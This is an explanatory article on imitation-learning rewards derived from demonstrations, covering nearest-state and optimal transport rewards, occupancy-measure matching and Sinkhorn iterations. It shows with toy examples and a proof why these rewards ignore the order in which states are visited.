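# Imitation rewards that ignore the order of states, and the methods that restore it

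## How a demonstration is turned into a reward

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from examples of an expert performing it. Each example, called a demonstration, is a recorded sequence of states or video frames, such as a log of a robot that a person steered by hand, or just a video. Many imitation methods use the demonstration to score the program's own behaviour, then train the program to raise that score. The score usually comes from comparing individual states or frames of the program's behaviour with those of the demonstration. A program can therefore score highly by reaching the right states in the wrong order, or by staying in a few of them. Temporal optimal transport, dynamic time warping, soft-DTW and ordered coverage restore some or all of the order information to the score.

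### Reinforcement learning in brief

The training is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the program that makes the decisions) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action in its current state, which leads to a new state. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a block and put it down at a target. The state contains the position, rotation and velocity of the arm and the block, and the action is a small movement of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, possibly with some randomness. One run of a policy from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in that run is a trajectory.

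A reward function assigns a number to each step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms weight that sum with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return of a trajectory is

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the discount factor, γ, determines the present value of future rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.9, it keeps less than 0.003 percent, so it has almost no effect on the agent's choices.

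The reward is the agent's only source of information about the task. If two trajectories have the same return, training does not favor either one, however different they look to a person watching.

### Why people compute rewards from demonstrations

In robotics, writing the reward function is often the hard part. In the block example, one could reward the block's progress towards the target, but this requires the block's position. A simulator provides that directly. On a real robot, the states of objects can be hard to estimate, as Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Teach a Robot to FISH*. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* that good reward design takes domain knowledge and a lot of manual tuning, and that a poor design leads to poor behaviour.

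A simple hand-written reward is 1 when the agent has solved the task and 0 otherwise. Fu and colleagues tried this on nine tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The average success rate was 20.8 percent, and on four tasks it was zero, presumably because the agent almost never succeeded by chance and so had nothing to learn from. Writing a reward by hand is even harder for tasks with several stages, because the reward has to track which stages the agent has already completed.

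Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, observe that for many applications practitioners find it more natural to provide a demonstration than a reward function. Behaviour cloning uses the demonstration without any reward, by training the agent to copy the expert's action in each state. But a plain video contains no actions. Even with actions, a small error takes the agent into states that the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow, and the errors compound. More data helps, but this can mean collecting hundreds of demonstrations, and Haldar and colleagues cite robot datasets with 200 and 400 per task. On the nine Meta-World tasks of Fu and colleagues, behaviour cloning averaged 2.5 percent.

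A reward computed from the demonstration lets the agent practise instead. Haldar and colleagues gave three kinds of robot one to three demonstrations per task, totalling less than a minute, and then at most twenty minutes of practice with a computed reward. The average success rate was 93 percent over nine tasks, including inserting a key and opening a door. Each task was tested in only five or ten trials, so the individual rates are rough, but the improvement over the robots' starting policies is large. None of those policies succeeded in more than half of its trials on any task.

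### From frames to rewards

Suppose the demonstration has T′ frames and the agent has just finished an episode of T frames. Every frame first goes through an encoder, a neural network that condenses an image into a list of numbers. Fu and colleagues use ResNet50, a standard pretrained image network, and leave it unchanged throughout. Haldar and colleagues train an encoder on the demonstrations and then freeze it. If the encoder kept changing, the same behaviour would receive different rewards at different points in training. They found that the frozen version trained more stably and performed better. No encoder is necessary where a simulator already describes the state in numbers, as in the benchmarks that Luo and colleagues use.

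The next step is to compute the cost matrix, a table of the distances between every agent state and every demonstrated state. It has T rows and T′ columns, and its entry c(i,j) is the distance between agent state i and demonstrated state j. The usual distance is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two states' lists of numbers. It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues count a badly chosen distance as one of the main reasons such rewards mislead the agent, and the later steps cannot correct it.

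The third step is to choose matching weights. A weight w_ij, zero or positive, expresses how much demonstrated state j counts in judging agent state i. The full table of these weights is the transport plan. Agent state i then receives the reward

r_i = −Σ_j w_ij c(i,j)

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, use this formula as the common form of a whole family of methods. The minus sign turns distance into reward, so zero is the best possible value. To see how much depends on the weights, take an agent state at distances 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 from three demonstrated states:

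- With all the weight on the nearest one, the reward is −0.1.
- With a weight of one third on each, it is about −0.47.
- With all the weight on the last one, perhaps because the episode is nearly over and the agent ought to be there by now, it is −0.9.

The agent did the same thing in all three cases.

Methods in this family differ mainly in how they choose w. The nearest-state reward, which Dong and colleagues call Min-Dist, puts a weight of 1 on the closest demonstrated state and 0 on all others. The optimal transport (OT) reward takes its weights from the matching with the smallest total weighted distance, given a fixed weight for every agent state and every demonstrated state. Other methods rule out matches between distant time steps, or matches that go backwards in time. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ordered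 coverage, which starts from the same table of distances but converts them into probabilities and multiplies these along the demonstration instead of taking the formula's weighted sum.

Many learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of the reward, so Luo and colleagues first pass each value through an exponential function, s(r) = α exp(βr), which squeezes all rewards into the range from 0 to α. They then run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the labelled episodes, using the computed rewards as if they had come with the task. In offline training, the episodes come from a fixed dataset and need labelling only once. Luo and colleagues report that labelling a million steps takes about one minute, against roughly twenty minutes for training. In online training, the agent keeps producing new episodes, and each needs its own labels. When the weights depend on the whole trajectory,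 as in optimal transport, labelling must also wait until the episode ends.

### Order, coverage and timing

An agent can match a demonstration in some respects, such as order, coverage or timing, but not in others. It matches the order if it reaches the demonstrated states in the same sequence, the coverage if it reaches all of them, and the timing if it reaches them at the same pace. A subgoal is a demonstrated state that the agent must reach. Huey and colleagues argue that a trajectory should earn more reward if it reaches the subgoals in the right order than in the wrong one, and more if it completes more of them.

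They leave timing free on purpose. In one of their tasks, the robot has to grasp a stick before it can push a water bottle with it, and the demonstration contains long pauses before the robot picks up the stick. An agent gains nothing by copying these pauses. This difference in pace between demonstration and agent is called temporal misalignment. It is common because people hesitate and robots have different bodies and speeds. Timing does matter in some tasks. For example, a robot that glues two parts together has to hold them until the glue sets. Whether the reward should account for pace therefore depends on the task, but a sequential task nearly always needs order and coverage.

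Four errors recur in the literature: reordering (visiting demonstrated states in the wrong sequence), skipping (leaving some out), looping (cycling among a few of them) and stalling (staying at one). These errors do not correspond one-to-one with the three properties. An agent that reorders states may still cover all of them, and one that skips states may visit the rest in the right order. Stalling affects only timing if the agent eventually moves on, but an agent that never moves on also fails to cover the remaining states.

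A very small world is enough to tell these cases apart. Its states are points on a line, the distance between x and y is |x − y|, and the agent may jump from any point to any other in one step. (Cosine distance would be useless here because it is zero between any two positive numbers.) The demonstration is (0, 1, 2, 3), and six agents try to imitate it.

| Agent | States visited | Order | Coverage | Timing |
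|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0, 1, 2, 3 | kept | 4 of 4 | same pace |
| Reordered | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 2 comes before 1 | 4 of 4 | same length |
| Skipping | 0, 1, 3, 3 | kept | 3 of 4 | reaches 3 one step early |
| Looping | 0, 1, 0, 1 | goes back to 0 | 2 of 4 | same length, never gets past 1 |
| Stalling, then finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | kept | 4 of 4 | reaches 2 and 3 two steps late |
| Never finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | kept | 2 of 4 | stuck at 1 from the second step |

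An agent's trajectory passes a test of both order and coverage if deleting zero or more of its steps can leave exactly 0, 1, 2, 3. The faithful agent and the agent that stalls and then finishes both pass, and the other four fail. If pace does not matter, only those two agents have done the task.

The example depends on the agent being able to jump. If it could move only one unit at a time, it would have to pass 1 to get from 0 to 2, and the environment would enforce the order whatever the reward was. In real tasks, the environment enforces only part of the order. A gripper must close around a block before lifting it, but a robot can shove the bottle with its bare gripper and pick up the stick afterwards. A good starting policy can also supply the order. The robots of Haldar and colleagues began with a policy that already roughly imitated the demonstration and learned only corrections to it,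 which may be part of why an OT reward with no time constraint worked so well for them.

Without such help, an agent trained on a reward that ignores order can hack the reward, scoring well without reproducing the demonstrated behaviour. Fu and colleagues make the milder claim that a reward without temporal order is under-constrained and that undesired solutions become more likely.

The loss of order is already visible in the cost matrix. For the reordered agent it looks like this:

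| Agent's step | Distance to 0 | Distance to 1 | Distance to 2 | Distance to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, at 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Step 2, at 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 3, at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Step 4, at 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The faithful agent has the same four rows with the middle two swapped. A rule that ignores the row numbers when choosing the weights w cannot tell the two agents apart. As long as the distances compare single frames, information about the agent's sequence can enter only through the weights.

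## What matching a state distribution settles and what it leaves open

Many imitation methods compare how often the agent and the expert visit each state, averaged over many episodes, instead of comparing individual trajectories. They train the agent until the two sets of frequencies agree. These frequencies don't record order, but the agent still reproduces the expert's order if the expert's action depends only on the current state and the agent matches the expert's states and actions exactly. The order problem therefore arises only under some further condition, and several such conditions are common in real imitation tasks.

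### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times that it visits each combination of state and action, with less weight on later visits. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define it by a formula equivalent to

ρ(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s and a_t = a)

where t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on, and P is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. Summing over the actions gives the state occupancy ρ(s). For an agent that walks once through the points 0, 1, 2, 3 with γ = 0.9, the four state occupancies are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. With γ = 1, they are plain expected visit counts, which stay finite in the examples below because every episode ends. Zhu and colleagues multiply the formula by 1 − γ, which makes the values add up to 1, so that they form a probability distribution.

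The environment restricts which occupancy measures are possible. An agent can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere else, so

ρ(s) = p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′)

Here p_0(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Syed and colleagues call these equations, together with the requirement that no value is negative, the Bellman flow constraints. The constraints restore some information about sequence. If the only way into a room is through a door, any policy that visits the room must also visit the doorway.

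The expected return of a policy is Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), the sum over state-action pairs of each pair's occupancy times its reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward that depends only on the current state and action.

### Why exact matching recovers a stationary expert

A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, without regard to the time or to anything that happened earlier. It may still be random. Syed and colleagues prove that every table of numbers that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of exactly one stationary policy, namely

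π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s,a′)

Uniqueness is easy to show because a stationary policy takes action a in a fixed share of its visits to s. Dividing the visits to the pair (s,a) by all visits to s must give that share. The ratio is 0/0 only in states the policy never visits, where any action will do. Syed and colleagues build on a method from Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. The method first solves for the occupancy measure, then calculates the policy from it.

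If a stationary expert and a stationary agent have exactly the same occupancy measure, the theorem implies that they follow the same rule in every state they visit. They also start from the same distribution and act in the same environment, so every ordered sequence of states and actions has the same probability under both.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use this correspondence to study a two-stage procedure. Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward. Because each occupancy measure belongs to one policy, they can rewrite the search over policies as a convex problem over occupancy measures, which is much easier to analyse. They find that if nothing restricts the reward function, the procedure yields a policy with exactly the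 expert's occupancy measure.

Exact matching is useless in practice, though. A few recorded episodes leave most state-action pairs of a large environment with a count of zero, and an exact match would forbid the agent from ever visiting them. Ho and Ermon therefore minimise

D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λ H(π)

where D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are equal, and H(π) measures the randomness of the policy. (They set λ to zero on all but one task.) To estimate the divergence, they train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's. The agent gets a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The two networks train in alternation, which is why the method counts as adversarial. This formulation is still in use, and *Matching Multiple Experts*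 (2026) restates it as background for imitation with several agents.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60 percent. Behaviour cloning did better than the method on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target.

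These results are strong, but they don't show whether the method can reproduce the order of states. Ho and Ermon trained their experts by reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations came from networks that map the current state to an action, which is the case the theorem covers. The tasks also have no subgoals to complete in order. An agent that balances, reaches or runs only needs to choose the right action in each state, whatever it did ten seconds earlier.

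### An expert with a memory

People remember what they did ten seconds earlier. For example, an expert might inspect two side rooms, B and C, that each lead only back to room A. The expert starts in A, inspects B, returns, inspects C, returns and stops, so the demonstration is A, B, A, C, A. In A the expert can go to B, go to C or stop, and makes each choice once.

A stationary policy that picks each of the three choices with probability 1/3 has the same undiscounted occupancy measure as the expert. It starts in A and returns there after two of the three choices, so its expected number of visits N to A satisfies N = 1 + (2/3)N, which gives N = 3. On average, it therefore makes each choice once, visiting B once and C once. But it produces the sequence A, B, A, C, A only if it chooses B, then C, then stop, which has probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, or just under 4 percent.

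Most of the policy's episodes look nothing like the demonstration. In a third of them it stops immediately, and in another third it visits only one of the side rooms, possibly several times. The test in the previous section is more lenient because it allows extra steps, as long as deleting them leaves the demonstrated sequence. An episode passes that test if the policy visits B and later C, which happens in one episode out of four.

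No other stationary policy would reproduce the exact sequence more often, because the probability of that sequence is the product of three probabilities that add up to 1, and the product is largest when all three are 1/3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the matching policy slightly favours B over C and reproduces the sequence slightly less often, about once in 28 episodes. To imitate this expert, the agent needs both a reward that depends on the order of states and a policy with some memory or a clock.

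The example does not conflict with the uniqueness theorem, which compares stationary policies only with each other. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman prove the general fact behind it in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022). For any policy with memory, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, provided that measure meets a mild finiteness condition, which always holds for γ below 1. They welcome this result because it extends theorems about memoryless policies to data collected by any policy. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to imitate a person, because a reward on state-action pairs cannot distinguish the person from a memoryless policy that acts quite differently. That policy can at least still produce the demonstrated behaviour, since Laroche and colleagues also show that it gives everything the original policy might do a probability above zero.

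Their example has a single state, in which the policy repeats one action n times and then takes another that ends the episode. The gluing robot from the previous section fits this example. Suppose the expert holds two parts together for 9 steps and then lets go. If the robot's state contains no clock, the matching stationary policy holds on with probability 0.9 and lets go with probability 0.1 at every step. It holds for 9 steps on average, as the expert does, but it lets go too early in 61 percent of episodes.

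Demonstrations from several people can cause the same trouble even if each person follows a stationary policy. Syed and colleagues call a policy mixed if it picks one of several stationary policies at the start of an episode and sticks to it, and they show how to convert any mixed policy into a single stationary one with the same expected return. Suppose one demonstrator always goes from A to B and another always goes from A to C. The converted policy chooses again between B and C at every visit to A, so it may alternate between them, which neither demonstrator did.

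### Missing actions, similar-looking states and small samples

The theorem also requires the matched distribution to include actions. Suppose an expert walks clockwise around a ring of rooms from a random starting room, and an agent walks anticlockwise. The agent visits every room as often as the expert does. Both policies are stationary, and their state occupancies agree for any discount factor. For this reason, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) warn in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* that matching the state distribution alone may fail on cyclic tasks. The problem arises whenever the demonstration is a video without recorded actions.

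Similar difficulties arise if the state description leaves something out. A single image of a swinging pendulum does not show which way it is moving, so an expert that pushes left or right depending on that direction seems to act differently in the same state. Torabi and colleagues address this by giving the policy a stack of four consecutive images and the discriminator a stack of three. An encoder can also create the problem by assigning nearly the same list of numbers to two frames that differ in a small but important detail. An expert whose policy is stationary in the real states then looks, in the encoded states, like the expert with a memory.

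Stacking frames helps against short gaps. In the example with the side rooms, the policy would only need the previous state along with the current one. It would go to B at the start, go to C after B, and stop after C. But if the expert pauses in A for one extra step each time, two frames are no longer enough. The stack has to be longer than the longest pause, and the stick demonstration of Huey and colleagues contains long pauses.

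Ho and Ermon soften the matching objective, so small differences from the expert are penalized only slightly. The size of a difference depends on how long it lasts rather than on how much it matters. Suppose an expert's episode takes 100 steps and one of them is essential, such as pressing a switch. An agent that does something else in that step differs from the expert in 1 percent of its visits.

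Many methods estimate the occupancy measure from a single episode. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) approximates it by giving each of the T steps of a trajectory the weight 1/T, without discounting. Zhu and colleagues call the state version of this a bag of states, since it contains the states but not their order. The random policy in the side-room example matches the expert only on average. In a single episode, it has a 2/27 probability of getting the counts right (three visits to A, one to B, one to C), so matching episode by episode would catch most of its skipping and looping. But an agent that reliably goes A, C, A, B, A has the right counts in every episode. Optimal transport rewards compare single episodes in this way, so their characteristic error is reordering.

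### Matching more than single states

One remedy is to match something richer. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) uses a discriminator that looks at single states. Torabi and colleagues instead give it pairs of consecutive states. The occupancy of such a pair is

ρ(s,s′) = Σ_a P(s′|s,a) π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s)

that is, the discounted visits to s times the probability of moving from s to s′. This settles the direction of travel around the ring, and it needs no recorded actions. Several policies can share the same pair occupancy. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which two actions have the same effect and a reward on state pairs cannot distinguish them. Torabi and colleagues do not mind, because the aim is to have the same effect on the world as the expert. If every action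 leads to its own next state, a state pair contains the same information as a state-action pair.

This is the case in the example with the side rooms, so state pairs do no better there than state-action pairs. The expert's path A, B, A, C, A and the path A, C, A, B, A contain the same four pairs, AB, BA, AC and CA. The pairs show which state directly follows which, but not which excursion comes first. Triples would distinguish the paths, since B, A, C occurs only in the expert's path and C, A, B only in the other. But if both paths include one extra step of waiting at each visit to A, their triples match too. Discounting preserves a little information about the order, because earlier visits get more weight. With γ = 0.99, moving the visit to B from the second position to the fourth lowers its weight from 0.99 to 0.97, a difference that an approximate match could easily miss.

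Another approach is to match the states separately at each time step. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) divides an episode of H steps into H matching problems and trains a separate policy for each. With the earlier policies fixed, the policy for step h learns to bring the distribution of the next observation close to the expert's. This solves the side-room task, because the first policy goes to B, the third goes to C, and the fifth stops. Fickinger and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the time step can be added to the state to tell repeated states apart. This would also make the match depend on timing, to the extent that the distance gives weight to the time step.

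Even matching the state distribution at each time step does not determine the whole sequence if the demonstrations vary. Suppose half of them are A, B, A, B, A and the other half are A, C, A, C, A. At the second and fourth positions, the expert is in B half the time and in C half the time. An agent that chooses between B and C independently and with equal probability at each of these positions matches the expert's distribution at every step, but half of its episodes contain both B and C, which no demonstration does.

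Matching settles the full order of states only when it compares whole trajectories. In *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) define their objective as a divergence between the agent's and the expert's state-transition trajectories. For training, they convert this objective into a reward that uses learned models of the environment's forward and backward dynamics. The reward probably scores one transition at a time, in which case it gives the agent no more information about distant history than matching state pairs would.

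For undiscounted counts and the single demonstration A, B, A, C, A, the options compare as follows.

| What the agent has to match | Does A, C, A, B, A pass? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | yes | direction of travel, order |
| State-action pairs | yes | order of events that are more than one step apart |
| Consecutive state pairs | yes | the same, and several actions may fit |
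| States at each time step | no | mixing of different demonstrations |
| Whole trajectories | no | nothing, if the match is exact |

The matches lower in the table preserve more of the order, but the last two also tie the agent to the expert's pace. An agent that waits for one step and then does everything correctly fails both of those tests. There are also so many possible whole trajectories that a single demonstration gives almost no information about their distribution. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, points out that matching state pairs assumes the agent can make the expert's transitions. A robot that moves half as fast cannot, and for such cases the survey suggests going back to single states, although this brings ambiguity.

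Torabi and colleagues' experiments suggest that requiring a fixed pace can hurt performance. They compared their method, which is based on state pairs, with time-contrastive networks, which reward the agent for being close to the demonstrated state at the same time step. The time-contrastive reward did badly on two walking and hopping tasks. It also failed on a double pendulum that the agent only had to keep upright, whereas their method came close to the expert. Torabi and colleagues suspect that the time-synchronised reward does not work for periodic movement and that synchronisation is too strict a requirement for balancing. They did not test this explanation separately, and the two methods differ in other ways. The explanation is still plausible for walking and hopping, because a gait has no first or last stride and so the reward only needs to capture the local order of states.

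### States that record progress

Matching often works in practice, even though it loses so much order in theory, largely because many actions leave a trace in later states. Once a robot grasps a stick, the stick stays in the gripper until the robot puts it down. An opened door stays open. Suppose that inspecting a side room means switching on its light, and that both lights are visible from A. The three visits to A are then three different states, with both lights off, one on, and both on. No state repeats, so the expert is stationary and the uniqueness theorem applies. An agent that starts with C reaches a state with only C's light on, which the expert never visits.

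When states carry traces of earlier steps, the environment rules out most reorderings, since an agent cannot hold a stick without first picking it up. A reward on single states is then enough to penalise the reorderings that remain possible. These traces also give short steps more weight in the reward. If grasping the stick takes 1 step out of 100 and the robot then holds it for 60 more, an agent that skips the grasp differs from the expert in 61 percent of its visits instead of 1 percent.

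This protection fails when an action leaves no trace, such as pressing a button that springs back, waving before bowing, or looking into a room. It also fails when a later action removes the trace, as when a robot opens a drawer and shuts it again. Even a lasting trace can be lost in encoding. A simulator may list the stick's position as a separate number, but in a camera image a thin stick can be a few dozen pixels, and the encoder may place frames with and without it at almost zero distance from each other. Traces also don't keep the agent moving, since an agent that picks up the stick and then stands still hasn't violated the order.

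### The same limit in terms of moments

*Of Moments and Matching* is the title of a 2021 paper that puts these methods into a common framework, and it gives a more general reason why the order gets lost. A moment is the expected total of some function f over an episode, for example the number of steps in room B. In *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), imitation is a game between two players. A discriminator picks the function f from a given class on which expert and agent differ most, and the agent tries to make that largest difference small:

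min_π max_f ( E_expert[Σ_t f(s_t,a_t)] − E_π[Σ_t f(s_t,a_t)] )

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) summarises the main result, a bound on how much worse than the expert an agent can perform if it approximately solves this game. The bound holds only if the class of functions contains the true reward. The class can consist of weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features, such as speed or the distance to other cars. It can also use a separate feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 otherwise. Syed and colleagues note that the totals of those features are the occupancy measure. Occupancy matching therefore gives the best guarantee possible with functions of a single step.

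A reward for doing things in order is outside this class. Let R be 1 if an episode includes a visit to B and a later visit to C, and 0 otherwise. The path A, B, A, C, A earns 1 and the path A, C, A, B, A earns 0. But both paths contain the same state-action pairs equally often, so every function of single states and actions has the same total on both, and no weighted sum of such functions can be 1 on one path and 0 on the other. Huey and colleagues state that a reward that depends on the history is not in the span of Markovian moments, meaning that one cannot build it from functions of the current state. In the side-room example, the random stationary policy matches the expert on every single-step moment, but its expected R is only 1/4, compared with 1 for the expert.

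The 2021 framework also allows the discriminator to use value functions, which predict total future reward from a given state and action. These have the same problem if their input is the current state, because the value of going from room A to C depends on whether the agent has already been in B.

The solution is to put the missing history into the state. If the state is "in A, having seen B" rather than just "in A", then R becomes an ordinary single-step reward, given on entering C with B already seen. So how the state is described partly determines whether a reward depends on history. A plain video, however, has no labels marking which frames count as having seen B. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* describes a related difficulty, in which the learner cannot observe information needed to compute the moments. For imitation from video, Huey and colleagues conclude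 that the reward should compare sequences rather than frames, and should depend on the agent's progress, as inferred from its past observations.

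## Why the optimal transport reward ignores reordering

The simplest reward that one can compute from a demonstration takes no account of the agent's past. It is the nearest-state reward, which Dong and colleagues define as

r(s) = −min_j c(s, s_j)

where s is the agent's current state, s_j is the j-th demonstrated state, and c can be any distance. In the example with the demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3), all six agents are on a demonstrated state at every step. They all receive a reward of zero throughout, which is the best possible value, whether or not they do the task. So does an agent that never leaves 0. If an episode begins at the first demonstrated state and the agent can stay there, doing nothing is an optimal policy. Dong and colleagues nevertheless found this reward adequate for training on many fixed datasets, though not for agents that collect their own experience.

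The optimal transport (OT) reward fixes how much each demonstrated state must count, so an agent can no longer collect the full reward from only one or two of them. But it can still visit the states in any order without losing reward.

### Fixed weights for every state

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, explain the matching with piles of earth and holes. Each of the agent's T states is a pile of size 1/T, and each of the T′ demonstrated states is a hole of size 1/T′. All the earth has to go into the holes, and moving an amount w over a distance c costs w times c. The best transport plan is the cheapest way to fill the holes:

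minimise Σ_i Σ_j w_ij c(i,j)

subject to w_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j w_ij = 1/T for every agent state i, and Σ_i w_ij = 1/T′ for every demonstrated state j.

If c is a true distance, the lowest cost is called the Wasserstein distance between the two collections of states. Zhu and colleagues point out that the name does not strictly apply when c is the cosine distance, which lacks some properties of a true distance, but many papers use the name anyway.

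The reward for each agent state is then minus its share of this cost, so an episode's rewards add up to minus the lowest cost.

For points on a line, we can find the best plan by sorting the agent's states and the demonstrated states and matching them from smallest to largest. The skipping agent's states are 0, 1, 3, 3. Three of them match exactly, but one visit to 3 has to be matched to the demonstrated 2, for a transport cost of 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The agent that stalls and then finishes spends half of its six steps at 1, where the demonstration spends a quarter. The surplus of 1/4 goes in equal parts to 0, 2 and 3, at distances 1, 1 and 2, for a transport cost of 1/12 + 1/12 + 2/12 = 1/3.

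| Agent | States visited | Did the task? | Total nearest-state penalty | OT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0, 1, 2, 3 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Reordered | 0, 2, 1, 3 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Skipping | 0, 1, 3, 3 | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stalling, then finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | yes | 0 | 1/3 |
| Never finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | no | 0 | 5/6 |
| Looping | 0, 1, 0, 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The OT reward clearly improves on the nearest-state reward, since the agents that miss half the demonstration now come last. But the reordered agent ties with the faithful one, and the skipping agent scores better than an agent that did everything correctly but paused in the middle. The reordered agent isn't penalized because sorting its states, 0, 2, 1, 3, discards the order in which it visited them.

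The fixed weights enforce coverage. Suppose the agent never gets closer than δ to demonstrated state j. State j must still receive weight 1/T′, all of which has to travel at least δ, so the transport cost is at least δ/T′. Leaving out a state therefore always makes the transport cost positive, but the cost may be small. If the missing state fills one frame of a 100-frame demonstration, the bound is only δ/100, while a pause that fills 60 frames has 60 percent of the total weight.

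With a true distance, the cost is zero only if the agent spends the same share of its steps in each state as the demonstration does. OT therefore partly accounts for pace, but it ignores when the agent visits each state.

### The entropy term and Sinkhorn's iterations

Finding the exact best plan is a linear programme. Zhu and colleagues put the work for two trajectories of N states each at the order of N³ log N operations, which is inconvenient for an agent that needs a new plan after every episode. Most implementations therefore solve a slightly different problem and minimise

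Σ_ij w_ij c(i,j) − ε H(w), where H(w) = −Σ_ij w_ij log w_ij

under the same constraints. H is the entropy of the plan, which is larger when the plan spreads its weight over many pairs, and ε controls how strongly the objective favours such spreading. The new problem has exactly one solution for any ε above zero, and a short iteration due to Sinkhorn finds it:

1. Compute K_ij = exp(−c(i,j)/ε) for every pair, so that close pairs get a number near 1 and distant pairs a number near 0. Set v_j = 1 for every demonstrated state.
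2. Set u_i = (1/T) / Σ_j K_ij v_j. The products u_i K_ij v_j now have the correct row totals.
3. Set v_j = (1/T′) / Σ_i K_ij u_i. This corrects the column totals and slightly upsets the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are close enough. The plan is w_ij = u_i K_ij v_j.

Each round takes on the order of N² operations. For the faithful agent and ε = 1, the first row correction leaves the column totals at 0.236, 0.264, 0.264 and 0.236 instead of 0.25. The column correction fixes them but leaves the row totals at 0.256, 0.244, 0.244 and 0.256, so the errors have shrunk by more than half. In the final plan, the agent's visit to 0 has a weight of 0.25, of which 0.168 goes to the demonstrated 0, 0.054 to 1, 0.020 to 2 and 0.008 to 3.

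This blurring raises even the faithful agent's transport cost from 0, a perfect score, to 0.52. Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing ε on the scale of typical distances, since a very small value makes the iteration slow and numerically unstable, and a very large one makes the distances matter little.

Too much blurring can even undo the coverage that the fixed weights were meant to enforce. At ε = 4, the faithful agent's cost is 1.04, but an agent that stands at 1 for all four steps has a cost of exactly 1, so it earns more reward. It does so by staying near the middle of the demonstration, where its average distance from the demonstrated states is small. One remedy is to subtract half the cost of matching the agent's trajectory to itself and half the cost of matching the demonstration to itself, so that a perfect match costs zero again. Zhu and colleagues report that much existing work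 uses the entropy term without this correction.

### Proof that the total does not depend on the order

Suppose we reorder the states of any agent trajectory, and let σ(i) be the old position of the state now in position i. Row i of the new cost matrix is then row σ(i) of the old one.

Take any plan w that the constraints allow for the old trajectory and rearrange its rows in the same way, so that w′_ij = w_σ(i)j. The new plan satisfies the constraints too. Every row still adds up to 1/T, because the required total is the same for all rows. Every column contains the same numbers in another order, so it still adds up to 1/T′. Each weight multiplies the same distance as before, so the total cost is unchanged. The entropy is a sum over all entries of the plan, so it doesn't change either.

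Every allowed plan for one trajectory thus has a counterpart for the other with the same value. The lowest value must be the same, and rearranging the rows of a best plan gives a best plan for the new trajectory. Its rewards satisfy

r′_i = r_σ(i)

which means that each state takes its reward along to its new position. The undiscounted total of the rewards is the same for every order. In an episode with 4 different states there are 24 such orders, and with 100 different states there are more than 10^157.

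Without the entropy term, ties between plans complicate this a little. The skipping agent visits 3 twice, and either visit can be matched to the skipped state 2, so one solver may penalize the third step and another the fourth, though the total is −0.25 either way. With the entropy term, there is only one best plan, and it penalizes both visits equally. The result also holds if Sinkhorn's iteration stops early, because reordering the rows reorders the u values in every round and leaves the v values unchanged. An exponential rescaling of each reward, such as the one Luo and colleagues use, preserves the result as long as each state keeps its own reward.

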